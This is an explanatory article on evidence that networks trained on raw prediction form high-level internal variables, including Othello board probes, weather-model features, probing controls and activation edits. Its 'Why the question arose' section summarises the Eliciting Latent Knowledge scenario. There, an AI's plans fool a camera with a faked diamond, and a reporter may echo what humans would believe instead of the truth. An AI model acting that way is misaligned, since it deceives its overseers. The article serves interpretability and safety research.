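# Evidence that networks trained on low-level prediction form high-level internal variables

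## The question, and what counts as low-level and high-level

Some neural networks learn only to predict raw data, without labels for what the data describe. A weather network receives winds, pressures and temperatures at points around the globe and outputs the same quantities for six hours later. Nothing in its input or output is labeled "cyclone". Another network learns from lists of moves in a board game and outputs the next move, without ever receiving a picture of the board. Both predict well, but that doesn't show that either has an internal quantity for the things a person would mention when describing the weather or the game. Each network may compute the cyclone or the board on the way to its answer, work only with the raw parts, or rely on many correlations that correspond to nothing a person would name. Researchers have tried to find out which by examining the networks' internal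 computations.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in stages called layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear step. The numbers computed at each layer for a given input are called activations. In training by prediction, a program shows the network part of a record, compares the network's prediction of the next item with the actual next item, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Low-level prediction is training of this kind in which the only target is the next raw item of data, such as a move, a pixel, a particle's position or a grid value.

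A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes one list of numbers at every layer for each position in a sequence. In models that predict the next item, each list can also depend on the lists for earlier positions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers for every move so far. Anything the network computes about the state of the game must be encoded in these unlabeled numbers.

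Accurate predictions do not reveal what a network's internal activations represent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives an example with networks trained to predict the next step of a walker on a grid. The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to a target and the time remaining. Transformers and recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence item by item and carries a running memory) both reached the best possible accuracy. The transformers' first stage of processing extracted exactly that summary of position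 and time, in a form the researchers could read off, but the recurrent networks did not isolate it as a separate stage. Equally good predictions can therefore come from differently organised computations, and researchers can tell these apart only by examining the activations.

### Parts and wholes in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a toy world in which the difference between parts and wholes is easy to see. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his *Scientific American* column in October 1970. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each live or dead. All cells update at once, in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours, diagonals included, are live. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is live at the next step, whatever it was before. A cell with exactly two stays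 as it is. With any other number, the cell is dead at the next step.

Most small patterns die out, freeze or flicker in place. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, travels. Here # marks a live cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
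. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The top cell at step 0 has one live neighbour, so it dies. The empty cell at the left end of the second row has three, so it comes alive. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right, and the cycle starts again. The arrangement persists, but the cells that form it change. Only one of the five original live cells is live at step 4, and none is by step 8.

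*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses this world to compare levels of description. At the level of cells nothing moves, since a cell is a fixed place that is on or off. One level up, lasting objects travel and collide, and a person can forecast them without working through the cells. For example, a glider with a clear path will be 25 cells further along its diagonal after 100 steps. Such a forecast can fail where the cell rule would not, because stray debris can break the glider. Gliders and other objects can in turn serve as the components of a general-purpose computer about 10 trillion cells in size. If that computer is running a chess program, an observer can predict its future most easily by thinking about chess.

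Dennett adds that Life has no hidden variables. The grid shows everything, and calling some of its cells a glider is a second, shorter way to describe them. A predictor that applied the rule to every cell would therefore predict every glider correctly without having a variable that represents a glider. This predictor is a pure low-level simulator, meaning that it computes only with the smallest parts of its world and has no variable that describes many of them at once.

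The philosopher James Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, finds the same relation between a gas and its particles. Boyle's law, by which pressure falls as volume rises at a fixed temperature, holds whatever the gas's molecules are, but only approximately and only when the volume changes slowly. A handful of particles in a vast space still obey their own laws, but they don't form a gas that Boyle's law could describe. Ladyman also warns against relying too heavily on Life, because it has one bottom level that determines everything, and because gliders show up in only one kind of data, whereas temperature shows up in many and so can be confirmed independently. The glider illustrates well what a whole is, but it is weak evidence about how easily a learner would find wholes in richer data.

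### Why the question arose

Much of the interest in pure low-level simulators comes from AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes in camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge the predicted video, and a search procedure picks the actions whose video looks best.

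Some plans produce a reassuring video by swapping the diamond for a fake or by tampering with the camera. The predictor got the video right, so it presumably computed the theft. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. But people can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and in those cases two different reporters give identical answers. One reporter translates what the predictor has computed about the room, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe, which is wrong exactly when the video misleads.

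If the predictor has a variable for the diamond, an honest reporter only has to find that variable and read it. If the predictor works only with atoms, the reporter must work out from an enormous number of positions whether some of them make up a diamond, and imitating the human viewer may then be simpler. An appendix to the report recasts the problem in the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks individual cells. The people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects. One of these, which the appendix calls D, is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that shifts by one cell diagonally in four steps. The report treats an atoms-only predictor as a useful simplified example but an unlikely outcome. Whether trained networks resemble one is partly an empirical question.

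### Three kinds of high-level variable

A high-level variable is a quantity inside the network that stands for something not given directly in the data. The term covers several quite different things.

A hidden state is the state of the process that generated the data. In Othello, it is the board position that the moves produce. The board counts as hidden even though the moves determine it completely and a short program can work it out. In other cases, the network has to infer the state from its effects. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined GraphCast, DeepMind's weather network, and found internal components that rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. Sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs, but it affects the air above it. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the match is only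 a correlation.

A coarse summary describes many low-level parts at once, as "glider" describes five cells and "cyclone" describes the winds and pressures at many grid points. The same study of GraphCast found a component that is active where there are tropical cyclones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, later found that a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern each relate to several components, with some overlap between them. Unlike sea ice, a cyclone is directly visible in GraphCast's input, as a glider is in its cells, because the network receives the winds and pressures that make it up. A cyclone component adds a grouping of those values.

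A law quantity, of which force is the standard example, appears in the rule of motion but is not observed. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the acceleration of each particle in simulated systems of four or eight particles. These networks compute a "message" for every pair of particles and add up the messages each particle receives. When training also pushed the messages to be compact, they closely matched the true forces in most of the systems, even though forces were not used as training targets.

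A force between two particles belongs to the same scale as the particles, so law quantities and coarse summaries need separate names. *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics* (2025) makes a similar distinction, noting that machine-learning searches for physical laws typically look for laws at the scale of the data, and that it is much less clear whether they can get from microscopic data to macroscopic laws. The network in that study formed a quantity that behaves like entropy, which is a coarse summary. But its task was to pick out which microscopic image showed the later state, which comes close to comparing entropies, rather than to predict the next raw item.

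### What each kind can show

"World model" is the usual name for a network's internal stand-in for the process behind its data, and it blurs these distinctions. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues gives the term a precise sense. Let *W* be the set of possible states of the world, and let α be the observation that turns a state into data. Let *f*₁ be the part of the network that turns data into activations. The activations contain a world model *M* if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to *M* and *g* from the activations to *M*, that always agree:

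φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* in *W*.

In words, reading the variable off the activations gives the same answer as reading it off the world. Two more conditions exclude trivial cases. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read *M* straight from the input, and as "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. These conditions also exclude less obvious cases. A theorem of Floris Takens shows that, under mild assumptions, 2*n* + 1 successive one-number measurements of a system with *n* dimensions are enough to reconstruct its full state. A network that predicts the next measurement may therefore seem to have discovered the hidden system when its window of past measurements already contained a copy of that system's state.

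The definition doesn't specify how much information φ must discard, which is what matters for pure low-level simulators. In Othello, *W* can be the set of board positions and φ can leave the board unchanged, so a network can satisfy every condition on the list without having abstracted anything. For a cyclone, φ discards nearly everything, since many arrangements of wind and pressure amount to a storm of the same strength in the same place.

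In Othello, a legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour, so the legal moves depend on what is on each square. Any program that simulates the game has to keep track of the board or something equivalent to it. The board is the lowest level of the game, as the cells are in Life. Finding it inside a network that saw only moves shows that the network recovered a hidden state, which counts against the idea that it merely memorised sequences, but does not show abstraction above the lowest level. A coarse summary would be, for example, which player has more discs, and predicting legal moves does not require it.

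Forces are a similar case. A simulator that moves particles one at a time needs something that functions as a force, so a pure low-level simulator could contain forces too. Finding forces in a network helps show how it has divided up the rule of motion, but not whether it has any variable for a planet or a gas.

The diamond in the vault is hidden, because tampering with the camera takes it out of view, and coarse, because it consists of a vast number of atoms. A predictor could track every atom behind a faked image and still have no variable for the diamond. Evidence that networks represent hidden states makes it more plausible that the information about the room is in the network, but only evidence of coarse summaries bears directly on whether it is in a form that a simple reporter could use. Even for coarse summaries, the "lowest level" depends on the data. GraphCast works on a quarter-degree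 grid, so each pressure value already summarizes a very large number of molecules. Its cyclone components are evidence that it combines grid values into larger units, but it had no atom-level data to compute with.

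## How a variable is found inside a network and how its use is tested

A researcher looking for a high-level variable in a network starts with the network's activations, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Weaker tests show that someone who already knows what to look for can read the variable from those numbers. Stronger tests show that the network's predictions depend on the variable.

### Probes

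A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable from another network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the true value is available, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the value from them. The network's own weights stay fixed. If *z* is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

*f*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*,

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a constant offset. Each output is a weighted sum of activations. A nonlinear probe inserts a small layer of its own:

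*f*(*z*) = *W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*z* + *b*₁) + *b*₂,

where *g* is a simple step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, fitted probes of both forms to 512 activations at a time, using about 1.2 million examples. Their nonlinear probe had 128 units in its extra layer. Many researchers prefer linear probes because the network's next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it could pick up the variable as easily as the probe does.

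Raw accuracy is a poor score, because some variables are easy to guess. Brodjian and colleagues use a skill score instead:

skill = 1 − (probe loss / loss of a trivial guess).

For categories, the loss is the error rate and the trivial guess is the most common category. For continuous quantities, the loss is the squared error and the trivial guess is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than the trivial guess scores 0.

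*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports the accuracy of linear probes fitted to BERT, a language network trained to fill in missing words. A probe for named entities (people, places and so on) was right for 93.53% of words, and a probe for the ends of phrases was right for 83.09%. Always giving the most common answer would be right 86.09% of the time for entities and 58.51% of the time for phrase ends. The entity probe's skill is therefore 1 − 6.47/13.91 = 0.53, while the phrase probe's is higher, at 1 − 16.91/41.49 = 0.59, despite its lower accuracy.

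### Baselines and control tasks

Even a high skill score may owe little to what the network learned. The variable may be easy to compute from the input, in which case the probe can do the computing itself. Two baselines help to measure this. The researcher fits the same probe to the raw input, and then to the activations of an untrained network with random weights. Brodjian and colleagues did both:

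| Variable and probe | Skill on raw input | Skill on untrained network | Skill on trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, linear | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 |
| Board in a variant where a disc's square fixes its colour, linear | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Positions and velocities of two moving discs, nonlinear | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.973 |

In ordinary Othello, training made the board much easier for a probe to decode. In the variant, a perfect probe score is no evidence of learning. For the moving discs, a probe reached most of its score before the network was trained. Random weights transform the input but can preserve the information in it, and a probe can sometimes decode the transformed version more easily than the original.

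The raw-input baseline matters most for coarse summaries, which a probe can often compute directly from the input. In the Game of Life, the number of live cells in a block is the sum of the cell values. A linear probe could read this number perfectly from a low-level simulator that stored only individual cells, because the probe would do the adding.

A flexible probe may also simply memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, a language network that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. The probe's real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by identifying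 the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could learn almost any labeling of the vocabulary. Cutting it to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Selectivity also distinguished between networks on which probes had similar accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but their selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. This suggests that the probe relied more on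 recognising individual words on the untrained network.

Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, presents them as the way to tell a rich representation from a powerful probe. They rest on the assumption that random labels guarantee that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Activations may themselves encode what the control requires, such as which word is present, so a low selectivity score may reflect the representation as well as the probe.

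The control also has to account for the shortcut available to the probe. In a board game, for example, a probe can estimate how full the board is from the move number alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a language model's step-by-step reasoning, where the outcome being probed was more common at early steps. One of its controls shuffles the true labels only among activations from the same step, so the step number can't explain a real probe's advantage over the control. All 50 of the study's main probes still beat this control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an especially clear result for probes that detect whether a running count is odd or even. Real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes trained on labels from the wrong sequences stayed within 0.2 percentage points of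 50%.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a model that rewrites a list of activations as a few active items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette applied one to GraphCast, which computes 512 activations at each of 40,962 points around the globe. The autoencoder takes in the 512 numbers *v* for one point and computes

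α = TopK(*W*enc(*v* − *b*)), and then *v̂* = *W*dec α + *b*.

The first step gives every feature in the dictionary a score. The TopK rule keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, for example, scores of 0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4 and 0.9 become 0, 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. The second step multiplies each remaining feature, a fixed list of 512 numbers, by its score and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt activations *v̂* as close as possible to the originals, *v*. One of MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionaries had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point.

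Earlier autoencoders kept most features inactive by adding a penalty on the total size of the scores. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), this penalty also shrinks the scores that should be large, whereas TopK sets the number of active features directly. Either way, researchers must still work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it.

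The dictionary depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched up the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) in both the encoding and decoding weights. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was active on fragments of words. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty agreed more than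 those trained with TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the units the network uses.

Later work makes the disagreement look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Under a looser matching rule, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average, and most features recurred either in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. Deleting the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to fall within the same region of activation space each time, even though their individual directions differed. A feature that recurs across retrainings is therefore better evidence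 than one from a single run, though most studies report only a single run.

Autoencoder results, like probe results, need to be compared with results from an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders fitted to random, untrained language networks often scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those fitted to trained ones. When MacMillan and Ouellette compared trained and untrained versions of GraphCast, the untrained version also produced features with daily and seasonal cycles, since those cycles are already in the weather data. Judging by eye, MacMillan and Ouellette found that the untrained network's most active features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's followed atmospheric phenomena more closely.

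### Interventions

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the activations that encode it and check whether the prediction changes as the variable's meaning implies. For example, if they change the encoded color of a disc on an Othello board from black to white, the network should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

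A linear probe suggests an edit directly. Suppose the probe reads the current state as *f*(*z*) and the researcher wants it to read *s*\* instead. The edited activations are

*z*\* = *z* + α*W*⁺(*s*\* − *f*(*z*)).

The term in brackets is the desired change in the reading. *W*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *W*, converts this into the smallest change in the activations that would produce it, and α here scales the change in the activations. When α = 1, the new reading equals the target exactly if the target is reachable. The network then computes its output from the edited activations.

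A nonlinear probe gives no single direction in which to move the activations, so researchers use gradient steering. They calculate which slight change to the activations would bring the probe's reading closer to the target, make that change, and repeat. Brodjian and colleagues took 100 such steps, then repeated the edit at every later layer so that the network could not restore the old value from layers the first edit had missed. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder can instead turn a single feature up or down. MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied one feature's score, rebuilt the activations, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the forecast.

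An edit can change a probe's reading without changing the network's output. Suppose two activations in a layer, *z*₁ and *z*₂, both equal the position of a disc on every ordinary input, but later layers use only *z*₂. A probe that reads *z*₁ would have a perfect score. When the disc is at position 2, the activations are (2, 2). To move the disc to 5, an edit based on the probe changes them to (5, 2). The probe now reads 5, but the network still predicts a disc at 2. Ordinary inputs cannot reveal this problem because the two activations are always equal on them.

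In a network trained on images of moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues made an edit that gave the probe exactly the target reading but did not move the disc in the predicted image. A different way of overwriting the activations did move it. A failed edit therefore shows only that one particular route does not control the output, not that the network lacks the variable. Successful edits need scrutiny too, because a large enough change can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the variable. Brodjian and colleagues therefore scored both the part of the output that should change and the whole output against what the real game or scene would produce after the same change.

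Another kind of intervention removes information. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues fit a linear probe for a property, delete the directions it uses from the activations, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing. The repetition is needed because a property may be readable along many directions. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", ablation being the deletion of part of a network's activity. Elazar and colleagues then measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions:

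| Property removed from BERT | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.09% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

BERT's last layer contained readable information about the ends of phrases, but deleting it did not harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties tested, a small sample, how well a probe could read a property had no detectable correlation with how much removing that property mattered. The phrase result applies only to the last layer, since earlier layers may already have used the information. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-end information lowered accuracy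 slightly, from 57.71% to 56.19%.

The random-deletion control is essential because removing a property can also remove a lot of other information. Erasing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions, which reduced word accuracy to 7.05%. Deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12.31%, so most of the drop would have happened whatever the directions encoded.

### Tests on outputs alone

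Researchers can also test for a hidden state without examining the network's internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. They define "world model" purely by the network's behaviour. A network has recovered the world if, after any history of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that the true state allows.

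Checking only whether a network's next step is legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the state of the world. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. It can make an illegal move only after a column fills up. In general, two states may permit the same next moves and differ only in what they permit many moves later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from one state but not the other, provided the description of the world has no redundant states.

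Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. For compression, they take two histories that lead to the same state, generate 30 continuations from the network after one history, and check whether the network also allows each continuation after the other history. A single disagreement counts as a failure for that pair. For distinction, they take histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of true differences between the states' continuations that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true.

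Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". The researchers took the start and end points from taxi records but generated the routes themselves. One set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

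| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could usually read the current location from its activations. But for 90% of the states tested, on average, it treated two routes to the same place differently. This weakness also affected its routes. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes remained valid, down from 99%. The network trained on random walks still completed 51% of its routes with 75% of its turns replaced.

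The same tests distinguished two Othello networks that had similar next-move accuracy and probe results. The network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. So what a network learns about a hidden state can depend heavily on how varied its training data are, even when the rules are the same.

The compression test is strict, because one slip in a full route is enough to fail. The random-walk network scored 100% when the test considered only the next turn, and its score fell to 50% only over full routes. The results also depend on a cut-off. A network gives every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a level (1%) above which a turn counted as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids the cut-off by searching for legal sequences that lead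 the network to make an illegal prediction. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how a network generalises when retrained on small new tasks, including one on planetary orbits.

### What each test can establish

Output tests cannot detect a high-level variable inside a network, because different computations can produce equally good predictions. The evidence for such a variable is most convincing when a probe reads it from the network's activations more accurately than the probe's baselines do, and editing the activations to change the variable's value changes the output to match.

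| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats the raw-input, untrained and control baselines | Training made the variable easier to read | Whether the network uses it |
| An autoencoder feature matches a variable | The match arose without labels | Whether another dictionary would contain it, and whether the network uses it |
| An edit changes the output as the variable's meaning implies | The output depends on what the edit changed | Whether the edit changed only that variable |
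| An edit fails | This edit does not control the output at this layer | Whether another edit would |
| Removing a property does more harm than random deletion | Later layers use the property or something correlated with it | Which of the two they use |
| Continuations match the true states | Predictions respect the hidden state in the cases tested | How the network computes them |

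## Board positions in networks trained on Othello and chess moves

Board games suit the search for internal variables because a short program can work out the true board after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore check every probe reading and every edit against the right answer. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training transformers on chess moves for this reason, and judged from the predicted moves whether the networks followed the board. Li and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside a network trained on game moves, and chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess.

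### What a list of Othello moves leaves out

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs change colour. A player who can't trap anything passes.

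Suppose Black opens with F4, White replies F3 and Black plays F2. The diagrams show the part of the board where this happens, with B for black discs and W for white ones:

```
start        after F4     after F3     after F2
   D E F        D E F        D E F        D E F
2  . . .     2  . . .     2  . . .     2  . . B
3  . . .     3  . . .     3  . . W     3  . . B
4  B W .     4  B B B     4  B W B     4  B W B
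5  W B .     5  W B .     5  W B .     5  W B .
```

The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but it doesn't show who owns each disc. In this game, the disc on E4 turns black and then white again, although E4 never appears in the list. White placed the disc on F3, but Black owns it one move later. To find out who owns each disc, a person would replay the game in order, since each flip depends on the colours left by earlier flips.

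### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games drawn from a set of about 140,000. The top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first network, 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed from the random games every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This cut a quarter of the tree of possible games, but a network trained on the rest had an error rate of only 0.02%.

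They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network had little effect on the accuracy of linear probes but greatly improved that of nonlinear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

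To test whether the network used this board, the researchers changed the encoded state of one square by gradient steering, from the fourth layer to the last. Legal play could reach the edited board in 1,000 test cases but not in another 1,000. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's *N* highest-ranked moves and the legal moves missing from them. Without changes to the activations, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the changes, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move in the top *N* takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 is therefore about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

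The unreachable boards are the harder test because no training game can contain them, so a stored list of training positions and suitable replies would not cover them.

The same kind of edit indicates which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed the encoded disc on each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the top-ranked move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered too in the network trained on championship games, which makes sense because it has to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

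### Mine and yours

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probes, rather than the network, may have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, did much to resolve this doubt by changing the labels. They took the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and probed it for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

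With these labels, a linear probe was right for 90.9% of squares after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. With labels of black and white, linear probes reached at most 75.0% and nonlinear probes at most 98.7%. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game would be right 61.8% of the time.

If you know whose turn it is, labelling discs "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black or white, but a linear probe can't convert one set of labels into the other. Suppose a disc counts as +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours, and the turn counts as +1 for Black and −1 for White. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black, and a linear probe can add these numbers but not multiply them. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because of their labels, even though the network had a linear code for the board.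 "Mine" and "yours" are also more useful labels for predicting legal moves, because they make the rule the same for both players.

A linear code allows a simpler kind of edit. Nanda and colleagues replaced gradient steering with a single addition at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *p* holds the probe's weights for the desired state of one square, and α sets the strength of the edit.

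Take the board after Black's opening move F4, with White to move. White owns only D5 and can play D3, F3 or F5. Suppose a researcher wants to change the encoded disc on E4 from yours (black) to mine (white). To keep the arithmetic short, let the layer have three activations instead of 512, with *x* = (−1, 2, −1). Let the probe's weights for E4 be (1, −1, 0) for mine, (−1, 1, 0) for yours and (0, 0, 1) for empty. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

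- mine: (−1 × 1) + (2 × −1) + (−1 × 0) = −3
- yours: (−1 × −1) + (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 3
- empty: (−1 × 0) + (2 × 0) + (−1 × 1) = −1

"Yours" has the highest score. Adding the weights for mine with α = 3 gives

*x*′ = (−1, 2, −1) + 3 × (1, −1, 0) = (2, −1, −1).

The scores are now 3 for mine, −3 for yours and −1 for empty, so the probe classifies the disc as White's own. If later layers use the same code, the predicted moves should change to those that are legal with a white disc on E4, which are C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4. F3 is no longer legal because it no longer traps anything. C4, E6 and G4 become legal because E4 can now close off a trapped line. This board is unreachable in a real game, because the move at F4 would have turned the disc on E4 black.

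In 1,000 test cases with the real network, this method reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as gradient steering did. Adding the weights for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that because the edits are additions, a researcher can in principle change several squares at once by adding several vectors.

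### Where a readable board could not be edited

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and edited their internal representation of the board one layer at a time. Even the one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where the probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly. But editing the representation did not change the one-layer network's predictions to match the edited board, though edits did work in a four-layer network.

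In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the choice of move, even though the probe classified 99.5% of squares correctly there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board position in its middle layers and that later computation uses the result.

This explanation also fits the one-layer network. After the last layer of any of these networks, the only remaining step is to score each move with a weighted sum. A move's legality depends on combinations of squares, which a weighted sum can't check in general. A network that represents the board only after its last layer therefore can't make much use of it, so the one-layer network must get most of its moves right by some cruder method.

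### A board that the network updates, or many local rules

The Othello transformer has eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time through a game that can have 60 moves. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so this method would take about as many layers as there are moves, as Nanda and colleagues point out. Researchers have given two accounts of how the network computes the board instead.

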